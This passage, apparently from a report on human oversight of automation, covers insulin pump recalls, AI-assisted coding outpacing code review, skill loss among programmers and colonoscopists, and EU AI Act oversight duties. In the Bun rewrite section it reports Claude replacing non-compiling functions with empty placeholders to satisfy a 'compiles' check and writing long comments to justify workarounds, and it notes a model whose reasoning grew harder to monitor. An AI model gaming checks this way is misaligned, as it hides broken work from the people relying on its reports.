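Both recall notices advise wearers to do a finger-prick test when the sensor reading doesn't match their symptoms. This advice is sensible, but it works least well for wearers with impaired awareness, who need it most. In the worked example, where the sensor shows 6 but the true glucose is 2, such a wearer feels normal, which matches the display, and so has no reason to test. A false low causes a similar problem, because someone who never feels their lows cannot conclude from feeling well that the alarm is wrong.

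Normal awareness is only a partial remedy. *Gold and Clarke Questionnaires Identify Different People With Insulin-Treated Diabetes* notes that more than half of the lows that sensors detect cause no symptoms, even in people with normal awareness. Testing at fixed times would not depend on symptoms, but it would bring back some of the work sensors were meant to remove, and a sensor could still fail between tests.

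The meter used for the check can fail too. In 2026 the FDA warned that TRUE METRIX meters, made by Trividia Health, show the same error code for a faulty test strip and for glucose above 600 milligrams per decilitre (about 33 mmol/L). Someone with dangerously high glucose might blame the strip, and someone with low or normal glucose might treat it as high. North Channel Star's *FDA warns risks of using TRUE METRIX blood glucose monitoring system* (2026), which reprints the warning, lists 114 serious injuries and one death. A meter whose faults are separate from the sensor's is still a better check than no meter, because the two are unlikely to be wrong at the same time and in the same direction.

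A second glucose sensor would allow a comparison of readings like the one Boeing added to the 737 MAX. But two sensors from the same faulty production line could agree and both be wrong, so measuring something different would be safer. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) authorised the Libre Duo, the first wearable device that tracks ketones as well as glucose. Ketones are acids that build up when the body lacks insulin, so a rise could reveal that a falsely low glucose reading or a blocked tube has left the wearer short of insulin. Ketones would be little help against an insulin overdose, because they stay low when there is plenty of insulin.

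### Alarms that interrupt treatment

A low-glucose alarm uses the same sensor as the dosing algorithm, so it stays silent when that sensor reads too high. Alarms can help with other faults, such as a blocked tube or a long gap in the data, but they may miss these too. In 2026 Insulet recalled some batches of its Omnipod pumps because a torn tube could leak insulin outside the body. Vidal's *Pods OMNIPOD (pompe à insuline externe)*, from a French medical reference publisher, quotes Insulet's warning that an Omnipod 5 in automated mode might or might not alert the wearer. People could therefore receive too little insulin without realising it. Insulet had received 24 reports of serious events worldwide.

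Too many alarms create a different problem, which clinicians call alarm fatigue. People silence alarms or stop responding to them, especially at night and after false alarms. An alarm that predicts low blood sugar gives the person more time to eat, but it will sometimes sound for a low that would never have happened. Bainbridge and Norman's concern about too many alarms is more pressing here because the same person has to live with them day and night.

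False alarms do more harm if the pump stops until someone responds. In November, Newsroom America (2026) relayed an FDA announcement about a recall of certain Tandem Mobi pumps that could detect a blockage where there was none. The pump then suspended insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted treatment. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October. Stopping is a reasonable response to a real blockage, but a wearer who sleeps through a false alarm gets no insulin from the pump until they wake and restart it.

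The parts that produce a pump's alarms can also interrupt treatment. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* for some Tandem t:slim X2 pumps concerns faulty speaker wiring that could stop insulin delivery. The FDA also reported that software in the Mobi pump could wrongly detect a failure of the motor that vibrates for alerts, and users then had to switch to their backup insulin.

### Dosing limits and fallback modes

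Real systems limit how much insulin they give at once and subtract insulin still active from earlier doses. A limit on each dose gives people time but does not remove the error. Suppose the system in the worked example can give only 60% of each dose it calculates and waits for each dose to take full effect, while the sensor continues to read 4 mmol/L too high.

| Dose | Sensor reading before | Units calculated | Units given | True glucose afterwards |
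|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Second | 8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Third | 6.8 | 0.4 | 0.24 | about 2.3 |

After the first dose, the wearer's glucose is still just above the usual threshold for a low, and the wearer has some hours to find the fault. Without a check, glucose keeps falling toward 2. The limit also slows treatment when the sensor is right, because the first dose brings someone at 11 down only to 8. A limit on the total dose over several hours would protect better against a persistent error, but it would leave more real highs untreated.

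Limits built into the software also depend on the software working correctly. PlainRecalls, a site that republishes FDA records, lists an October 2025 recall of 122,958 Tandem pumps that could give an unexpected automatic correction dose when paired with one type of sensor.

If the system loses its sensor data, it can fall back on a fixed insulin programme that the wearer and their doctor set in advance. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) describes a software defect that made this fallback useful. After a gap in the sensor data, the pump could misjudge the glucose trend if the reading at either end of the gap was above 255 milligrams per decilitre (about 14 mmol/L), and might then give too much or too little insulin. Tandem told users to switch the automation off and let the pump follow their programmed profile, which kept some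 insulin flowing without the faulty part. The recall record covers only 85 Mobi pumps.

A fallback needs someone or something to notice the fault. A pump can easily detect missing data, but a false reading of 11 looks the same as a true one. The wearer also has to manage without automation, which is not rare. Dexcom's summary of the trial by Brown and colleagues reports a median of 90% of time in closed-loop mode, which leaves more than two hours a day without it. In *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy*, a trial with 26 people on dialysis, the only severe low occurred during the closed-loop period, while the closed loop was not operating. One event proves little, but it is a reason to test how safely people manage when the automation is off, and whether they keep the skill to dose insulin themselves.

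### Systems that users can inspect and change

Some people with diabetes have built their own automated systems from commercial pumps and sensors. Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, began in 2013 by making her sensor's alarm louder because she was afraid of sleeping through it. She and Scott Leibrand later developed OpenAPS, whose design and code anyone can read and adapt. Users can see how the system calculated a dose, change its limits and share a correction without waiting for a manufacturer.

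The algorithm can perform well. In a New Zealand trial published by Burnside and colleagues in 2022, 97 children and adults used either an open-source system or a pump and sensor without automated dosing for 24 weeks. Time in range was 14 percentage points higher in the open-source group, and nobody in either group had a severe low. The researchers supplied and supported the system, so the trial did not test what happens when users rewrite it.

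Open code would help an expert user find a defect like the one in Tandem's handling of data gaps, but it cannot expose a bad sensor. A user can see from the code how a reading of 11 becomes a dose of 2.5 units, but not that the true glucose was 7. Most users will also depend on a small number of volunteers to check the code. Users who can change the code can tighten a dosing limit, but they can also loosen it, perhaps because the system seems too slow to bring down high glucose. A looser limit leaves them less time to catch a false reading.

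## Programmers and doctors who work with AI assistants

A programmer who works with an AI assistant can check the machine's work more directly than the wearer of an insulin pump can. Every line the assistant writes appears on the screen, the programmer can reject any of it, and shared projects keep old versions so that people can undo changes. But the programmer may not understand what the new code does or where it could fail. A doctor whose software marks suspicious spots on a video image can have the same problem, even though the doctor can also see the image.

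People can lose this understanding because there is too much to examine or they no longer have the skill to find a mistake. They can also misjudge how much the assistant is helping, and so see little reason to look more closely.

### More code than colleagues can review

Programmers on a shared project usually submit each change as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main code. Review catches defects and spreads knowledge of the code through the team.

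*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged each month. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and based their estimates on the 564 developers active for at least three months.

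The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably did not cause all of this increase. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues' main estimate was that AI multiplied the number of pull requests by 1.46. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not raise the count by cutting their work into smaller pieces.

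The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Automated AI review covered much of the difference.

| Share of pull requests | Early in the period | Late in the period |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
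| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment. If the percentages and the growth in volume cover roughly the same months, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two thirds, while the number that nobody but the author and perhaps a machine had looked at rose about ninefold.

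The company did not get faster at careful review either. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took 73 hours or more in 2026, up from about 63 hours before the surge. The company kept up by letting more code bypass this review.

This was a single company that had embraced AI, but data from elsewhere suggest a similar strain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines over time, even on pull requests that showed no trace of AI. Pull requests with a trace of AI were usually less likely to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. That gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it.

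*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged open-source pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Project owners merging their own work cannot fully explain this, because contributors with little ownership of the code had their AI-assisted changes merged faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

A reviewer may not know that AI wrote the code. By the end of the period studied in *Comprehension Audits*, only 17% of pull requests contained traceable AI use, and a programmer who pastes code from a chat window may leave no trace. At the company He and colleagues studied, 113 developers had never adopted the AI tools according to the usage logs, but 36 of them had submitted at least one pull request with the company's "created by AI" label.

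### What a flat revert rate can show

In a study by He and colleagues, reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests as AI use grew. If people were approving bad code, that share should have risen. Programmers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, after the researchers adjusted for how busy the programmers were.

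This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Code that crashed as soon as it ran would have led to more reverts, whether or not anyone had read it first. But a revert also requires someone to notice the defect. Let $d$ be the share of merged changes with a serious defect, and $q$ the probability that someone discovers such a defect and undoes the change during the period. The revert rate is then

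$$r = d\,q .$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4% of changes are defective and people catch and revert half of them, so the revert rate is 2%. If less careful review raises the defective share to 6%, and people catch only a third because fewer of them know the code, the revert rate is still 2%. But the defects left in the code have doubled, from 2% of changes to 4%.

A flat rate is therefore more reassuring about obvious failures than about hidden ones, such as a security hole that nobody triggers for a year. Programmers may also repair a defect instead of undoing the change that caused it. He and colleagues estimate that, at the company's April 2026 level of AI use, each developer submitted 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, while pull requests overall rose 1.8-fold. They could not tell whether these fixes were for old defects or new ones in AI-written code. Some of the increase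 may also come from AI tools writing clearer titles, which made fixes easier to count.

The merge rate is even less informative, because a lenient reviewer merges more. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss undiscovered defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain.

### The Bun rewrite

Some changes are too large for anyone to read in the time available. Bun is a widely used program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, bought Bun in December 2025, and Bun's creator now works there. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he had Claude translate the whole program from the programming language Zig into Rust. He chose Rust because its compiler, the software that turns code into a working program, rejects many of the memory errors that had been a persistent problem in Bun.

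The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. One engineer supervised up to 64 copies of Claude working at once, and the translation took 11 days in May 2026. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

At an assumed 500 lines an hour, reading the original alone would take about 1,070 hours, or 27 working weeks of 40 hours. The 11 days contained only 264 hours, including nights, and the new version added more than a million lines. Sumner relied on other checks:

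- Bun already had a test suite, which made more than a million individual checks on Linux. Its authors had written it in a third language, TypeScript, so it worked on the old and new versions alike. Sumner confirmed that the tests were actually running and that nobody had skipped or deleted any.
- The Rust compiler found about 16,000 errors, which the copies of Claude then worked through.
- At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume that it was wrong.
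- Sumner read the translation rules, watched the output for problems and compared a lot of the old and new code side by side.

When he found a recurring problem, he corrected the instructions and had Claude redo the work. Once, when he had asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced functions that did not compile with empty placeholders. Empty functions compile, so checking only that the code compiled would not have revealed the problem.

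The new version passed every test before Sumner merged it. He later counted 19 known regressions, things that had worked before but no longer did, and reports that the team has fixed them all. The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has run on it since June, which Willison (2026) independently confirmed by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the installed program.

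More reading might not have caught the regressions, because most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line checked a result and also carried out a necessary step. The Rust version runs during testing but is left out of the finished product, so the step no longer happens. Someone comparing the two lines by eye could easily miss this.

A translation is an unusually favourable case, though. The old program defined the correct behaviour, and the tests covered much of it. For a new feature, someone has to decide what the correct behaviour is before any test can check it. The team also still understood the code, because the translation followed the original so closely that anyone who knew the old version could navigate the new one. They would have had no such internal model of half a million lines of newly designed code.

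The AI reviewers were also copies of the model that had written the code, so they may miss the same errors it does. Sumner is describing the success of a product that his employer sells.

### Misjudging one's own speed

Programmers can also be wrong about whether the assistant saves them time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a randomised trial at METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly assigned whether the developer could use AI.

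The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had shortened them by 20%. But the tasks on which they could use AI took 19% longer.

The developers had recorded the time for each task themselves and still had the opposite impression. A likely reason is that nobody does the same task twice, once with AI and once without, so a developer sees how long the task took but has to imagine how long it would have taken otherwise.

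The slowdown result is now out of date. It came from a small group using tools from the first half of 2025, and the confidence interval for the increase in task time ran from 2% to 39%. One participant (*I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*) also kept some tasks out of the trial because they seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. The same participant warned that it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later.

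METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out the possibility that AI made no difference.

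METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. Some ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long they had spent on each task. Lower pay than in the first trial probably made the problem worse. METR thinks it likely that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but says the trial is only very weak evidence of how much.

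Developers report large gains from AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. They estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work, with medians of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. METR expected the speed estimate to be higher than the value estimates, because people may use AI to quickly do tasks that were hardly worth doing before.

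There are reasons to doubt both. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. It could inspect the finished work of two, and concluded that both had overstated the increase. Only about 2% of people contacted by email responded, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to.

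METR knows of only one study, its own from 2025, that compared people's estimates with experimental results for the same people and the same measure. Developers may have become better judges since then, but until someone repeats the comparison, their reports are weak evidence of how much time they save. A prosthesis wearer's feeling of control is similarly weak evidence of actual control.

### Skill that does not form

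To correct an assistant, a programmer has to recognise faulty code and work out why it fails. People learn much of this by writing code and fixing their own mistakes, work that assistants take over.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested the effect in randomised experiments at Anthropic. The participants were 52 mostly junior engineers who had used the programming language Python every week for at least a year. They had to learn Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. All completed two coding tasks and then took a quiz, but only one group had an AI assistant during the tasks.

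The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, which Anthropic reports as a significant difference ($p = 0.01$). The gap was widest on questions about debugging. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference was not significant, so on average people learned less without clearly saving time. Participants had used AI assistants before, according to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*, so inexperience with them does not explain the result.

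How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. InfoQ (2026) describes a chart of the results that links high skill with conceptual questions and a hybrid style of use, and low skill with progressively heavier reliance and repeated requests to the AI. *The Hidden Cost of AI Assistance*, a blog post about the paper, adds that people who asked the AI to explain concepts still learned, and were nearly as fast as those who delegated all the work.

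The experiment did not test whether asking for explanations works as a remedy. The assistant was assigned at random, but participants chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may be people who learn more anyway. Only about half of the 52 participants had AI, so each style of use describes just a handful of people. The quiz came straight after the tasks, and an engineer who used Trio every day for a year might catch up.

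*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) describes another experiment, in which novices built an app and the researchers then secretly damaged it. They removed an instruction that made the program wait for a reply, along with the code that restored the earlier state after a failure. The app still seemed to work under ideal conditions. Participants who had used AI without restrictions tended to look for the fault in the buttons and other visible parts, but it was in the code that fetched data. Their app had worked the first time, so they had never had to understand that code.

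The effect also appears outside programming. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. People again chose whether to ask, so those who found the puzzles hard may simply have asked more. The initial test without AI partly addresses this, because it measures how well people could solve the puzzles beforehand.

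*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar pattern across controlled experiments. People often perform better with AI while their unaided ability stays the same or declines, though much depends on how the interaction is designed. The paper does not claim that AI is eroding learning at large. Companies that provide AI can see how millions of people use it but not what those people can do without it, and experiments measure ability only in small groups.

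Finished code does not show whether a programmer used AI to practise more or to avoid practice. To try to distinguish the two, Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces is a programming contest website that does not enforce limits on AI. Yao checked which users qualified for two international competitions where supervisors prevent AI use. The results are consistent with these competitions admitting people who add AI to their practice and excluding those who replace practice with it. The study is observational, so other differences between the two groups could explain the results.

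### Skill that may fade

Experts who learned their job before AI arrived can lose skills they already have. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and patients whose doctors find more of them are less likely to die of bowel cancer. The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Software can now mark suspected growths on the live video.

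*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews in detail a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, who used records from four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the introduction and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it.

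The adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall. If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors missed adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 examinations than they would have at the earlier rate.

But the two groups of patients may have differed. Nobody assigned the patients at random, and the later group includes only those whom doctors examined without AI after it became available. If doctors tended to use AI for higher-risk patients, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas. The review also lists seasonal variation and other changes over time as possible causes. The association remained after statistical adjustment for several factors, with odds of detection about 31% lower once AI arrived, but the adjustment could correct only for what the hospitals had recorded.

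Even if AI did cause the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have got used to the software drawing their attention to one part of the image, and searched less actively when it was off. On Bainbridge's account, skill would fade gradually from lack of practice, and three months is a short time for an expert to forget how to recognise an adenoma. The habit of searching for adenomas might come back faster than the ability to recognise one.

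*Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence of this kind of skill loss in medicine and found only the Polish study. A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studies the question prospectively in doctors with different levels of experience. It uses a simpler measure from Norway's national register, the share of examinations that find a polyp of at least 5 mm. This only approximates the adenoma rate, because not every polyp is an adenoma. The trial report also cites recent studies in ordinary practice that have raised doubts about how much the software helps detection. If the benefit is small, even a modest loss of unaided skill could outweigh it for patients whose doctors sometimes work without the software.

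### Remedies

Smaller changes are an obvious answer to overloaded reviewers, who can follow 60 lines more easily than 600. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from AI agents merged faster on average than those from people, and suggests, without testing it, that a narrower scope may explain this. Fast merging is also a poor sign of understanding, since the quickly merged changes in *On Autopilot?* were often ones that nobody else had reviewed. Dividing a 600-line change into ten makes each fault easier to locate and undo, but reviewers still have 600 lines to read and no more time to read them.

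He and colleagues propose that companies manage those hours directly by setting targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, deciding in advance which changes can go through without human review, and tracking the code that people no longer read. This would at least stop a company from mistaking silent approvals for careful review. The paper documents the problem but does not test the advice.

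Explanations have better support, at least for learning, because participants in the Anthropic experiment who asked for them seem to have learned more. But an explanation can make bad code look acceptable. During the Bun rewrite, Claude began adding long comments to justify its workarounds, and Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it. Some AI models also write out their reasoning as they work, but OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor.

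A person could also commit to an answer before seeing the machine's. A programmer would write down where the fault probably lies, or a doctor would mark a suspicious spot before the software did. The difference between the two answers then shows what the person or the machine missed, and people learn an internal model from this kind of comparison. The timing of the machine's advice may also affect attention, since clinicians in the catheter study found a constant stream of it distracting.

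The logic-puzzle experiment gives this idea some indirect support, because the researchers associate weaker learning with help that replaces people's own reasoning. Requiring a prediction would also make help take slightly more effort to request, and people in that experiment asked for less help when it cost more. But someone with forty pull requests to approve can type any guess to get past the question.

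In the Polish study, the 19 doctors still did examinations without AI after the software arrived, an average of 34 each in three months. If AI did cause the fall in detection, that much practice did not prevent it, so occasional practice without the assistant may not be enough. Doctors who miss an adenoma usually get no sign of it at the time, so practice in which they later learn what they overlooked might work better than simply switching the software off.

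Regular tests without AI can show whether a skill has declined, even if they do not restore it. Yao's supervised contests do this for competitive programmers, and *Comprehension Audits* proposes auditing how well people understand the work that AI does for them. Occasional tasks without AI would also give programmers the baseline they lack for judging their own speed.

Persuading people to work without AI may be difficult. METR offered developers $50 an hour to do some of their tasks without it, and one developer finished none of those tasks. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

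## What the law requires of human oversight

A hospital that buys software to mark adenomas can largely decide how to keep its doctors alert to the software's mistakes. In the European Union, keeping them alert will partly become a legal duty. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places extensive requirements on "high-risk" AI systems, and Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee these systems during use.

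### What Article 14 says an overseer must be able to do

The July 2026 text in the European Commission's *Article 14* begins with design. A high-risk system must have an interface that lets people oversee it effectively, in order to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This includes risks from misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. The system must enable the overseer to:

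- understand its relevant capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide in any situation not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

The last item requires more than a way to stop the system, because the system must halt in a "safe state." The cutoff switches on the 737 MAX stopped MCAS but did not leave the Ethiopian aircraft in a safe state.

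The item on automation bias may achieve less, because a person can know that they may trust a machine too much and still not know when it is wrong. In the test-track experiments with self-driving cars, reminders to watch the road did not prevent collisions.

Each of these abilities is required only "as appropriate and proportionate". The article sets no deadline for noticing a fault and no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. Its only numerical rule covers remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

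### Duties of the provider and the deployer

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. For colonoscopy software, the provider would be the software company and the deployer the hospital. The provider must build oversight measures into the product where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

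The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties the hospital would have as the deployer. It would have to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It would also have to monitor the software and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the hospital had reason to think the software could be dangerous even when doctors used it as instructed, it would have to suspend use and inform the company and the authorities.

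Beyond this, the hospital may organise the work as it likes. Article 26 does not mention tests of unaided skill or practice without the software, so it is unclear whether a doctor who finds fewer adenomas unaided than before still has the "necessary competence".

### When the duties begin

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU's legislators postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

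| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Older designs can remain exempt for longer. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a new insulin pump in July 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting Article 14 until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

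Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to aircraft or cars, which have their own safety laws. For aircraft, the Act instead amends aviation law to require EU bodies to take its high-risk requirements into account when they write rules for AI safety components.

### Whether a prosthetic hand or an insulin pump is high-risk

A device first has to contain an AI system as the Act defines it. The Utah hand, which uses a trained neural network to estimate the distance to an object, almost certainly does. An insulin pump that follows a fixed formula might not. The amendment's list of AI technologies, which helps authorities decide who is qualified to assess them, includes expert systems and systems based on optimisation. This suggests that a fuzzy-logic or model predictive controller could also count as an AI system.

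Mondaq's *EU New Guidance on the Interplay Between Medical Device Regulations* summarises guidance that the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, MDCG (2025), issued with the Artificial Intelligence Board. According to that summary, medical AI is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one and also requires assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before they go on sale. Manufacturers can assess most devices in the lowest risk class themselves, but higher classes need a notified body.

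An automated insulin pump would very probably need one, since a dosing error can kill the wearer. Its dosing algorithm would also count as a safety component, because the amended definition covers any component whose failure endangers health.

The hand is harder to classify. The amendment excludes user assistance that has no bearing on safety, and the manufacturer might describe the shared controller that way. But the exclusion does not apply if a malfunction would endanger someone, as it could if the hand let go of a stair rail. Whether Article 14 applies may therefore depend on whether a notified body must assess the hand. If the hand is in the lowest class and its manufacturer can assess it alone, it is not high-risk under this test, so Article 14 does not apply. Adding AI does not by itself change this, because the AI Act does not alter a device's medical class, according to OpenRegulatory's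 *MDCG 2025-6* (2026).

A wearer could thus share control of every grasp with a machine that carries no legal duty of human oversight. That is defensible if the hand can do little harm, but the class reflects the device's risk, not how much control it takes from the wearer.

Article 14 may not apply in full even to the pump. By August 2027 the European Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equivalent protection, and it may limit the Act's requirements for those products, including the oversight requirement.

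### When the wearer is the overseer

Article 14 seems to assume that an organisation assigns someone to watch the system. But a person who wears an insulin pump at home is user, patient and overseer at once. The Act's definition of a deployer, which the German technology association VDE quotes, excludes people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity. The wearer is therefore not a deployer, and unless a clinic counts as one, nobody has to make sure that the wearer has the training and support that Article 26 requires for overseers.

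This makes the provider's role more important. Measures it leaves to the deployer are of little use if there is no deployer, so the provider has to build protection for the wearer into the device. The list of abilities is also awkward to apply because it describes a system supplied "to the deployer", but the general duty to design for effective oversight still holds.

Some of the abilities are hard to give a wearer. A pump user can disregard a recommended meal dose but cannot remove insulin already under the skin. Monitoring for anomalies is difficult if the only glucose reading comes from a faulty sensor and the wearer has no symptoms to compare it with.

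#### What a stop button would do

In the worked example of an insulin pump with a limit on each dose, if the wearer switched the pump off straight after the second dose, their glucose would still drop to 2.8 mmol/L and they would need sugar. A wearer who left it off for many hours without injecting insulin could develop ketoacidosis. A halt in a safe state would more plausibly mean stopping the automatic adjustments and returning to a pre-set insulin programme. But that programme would be unsafe for someone whose glucose was already falling, and useless if the tube had torn. Low glucose can also leave the wearer too confused to press any button.

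The safe state for the hand depends on what it is holding. The fingers should freeze around a full cup and open if they are holding a hot pan handle, but opening them is dangerous if the person is gripping a stair rail.

Switching off only the machine's share of control sounds safer, but it could also cause an accident. In the simplified formula for the Utah hand, $s = m + (1-m)h$, suppose the finger touches a cup at $m = 0.75$ and the wearer gives a light closing command of $h = 0.2$. The finger is then at

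$$s = 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.80 .$$

If a stop button returned the finger to direct control at once, the wearer's same command would set it to position 0.2. The hand would open and drop the cup, even though the wearer had not relaxed a muscle. Similarly, when the captain of Flight 006 disconnected the autopilot, the plane lost the correction the autopilot was still applying. A better button would hold the finger still until the wearer's command matched the finger's position, and the wearer would have a separate way to release the object immediately.

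### The argument that oversight rules protect bad systems

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines more than forty policies that call for a person to oversee or take part in algorithmic decisions. Green argues that people cannot reliably do the oversight these policies ask of them. He also argues that the policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can cite the human overseer instead of showing that the algorithm is fit for use.

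The first part of this argument does not hold for all machines. In the catheter study, clinicians usually succeeded when they advanced the wire and the AI twisted it, but mostly failed when the AI advanced the wire and they twisted it, so their ability to correct the AI depended on which control they had. It is also easier for a clinician to see a wire enter the wrong artery than for an official to judge whether a risk score is fair.

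Green's point about legitimacy still holds despite this objection. A policy that doesn't require anyone to check whether overseers can correct the machine will allow both the arrangement that mostly failed and the one that usually worked.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price criticize lawmakers for noticing a weakness in an algorithm and adding a person to make up for it. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Combining a person and a machine creates new problems, such as clumsy handovers, so their strengths don't simply add up as the lists suggest. The three scholars disagree about how far to trust algorithms and take no collective position on whether a person or a machine should make a given decision.

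They want lawmakers to specify the role of the person overseeing a system, since correcting errors is only one possibility. A judge who uses an algorithm to help decide a sentence may be there because a defendant deserves a human decision and a justification, even if the judge doesn't make the decision more accurate. Others are there mainly to take the blame or to keep a job. A clerk who can only say that the computer won't allow something doesn't correct any errors, but the office can still claim that a person was involved.

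Formal authority may also make little difference. Many American states require doctors to consult an algorithm that scores a patient's risk of misusing opioids. Its maker insists that the score does not replace the doctor's judgement. But a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing, so the safest course may be to refuse opioids to a cancer patient whom the algorithm has wrongly flagged. Article 26 would give such a doctor "authority" but would not remove the threat of prosecution.

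Making overseers more suspicious is not a general solution either. The captain of the USS John McCain, an American warship, distrusted its glitchy navigation system and often used the backup manual mode. That mode switched off built-in safeguards, and Crootof and colleagues say this made the ship's later accident possible.

#### How much the final Act improved on the draft

Crootof and colleagues used the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of what to avoid. The draft made providers responsible for the product and told users to follow the instructions, so nobody was responsible for the combination of person and machine. Users had no duty to train an overseer or give that person authority. The draft focused on giving the overseer more powers and said little about known human weaknesses. Crootof and colleagues feared this would overload overseers and set them up to take the blame.

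The final Act addresses part of this. Deployers must now assign oversight to trained people with authority, and must support them. The draft required overseers to "fully understand" a system, but the final text requires them to "properly understand" it, which is at least possible. Responsibility is still divided, however, and neither article limits workload, shift length or the number of systems one person may watch. A hospital could perhaps be held to such limits under "necessary support", though this is not stated in the text.

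### Lessons from railways, reactors and medical devices

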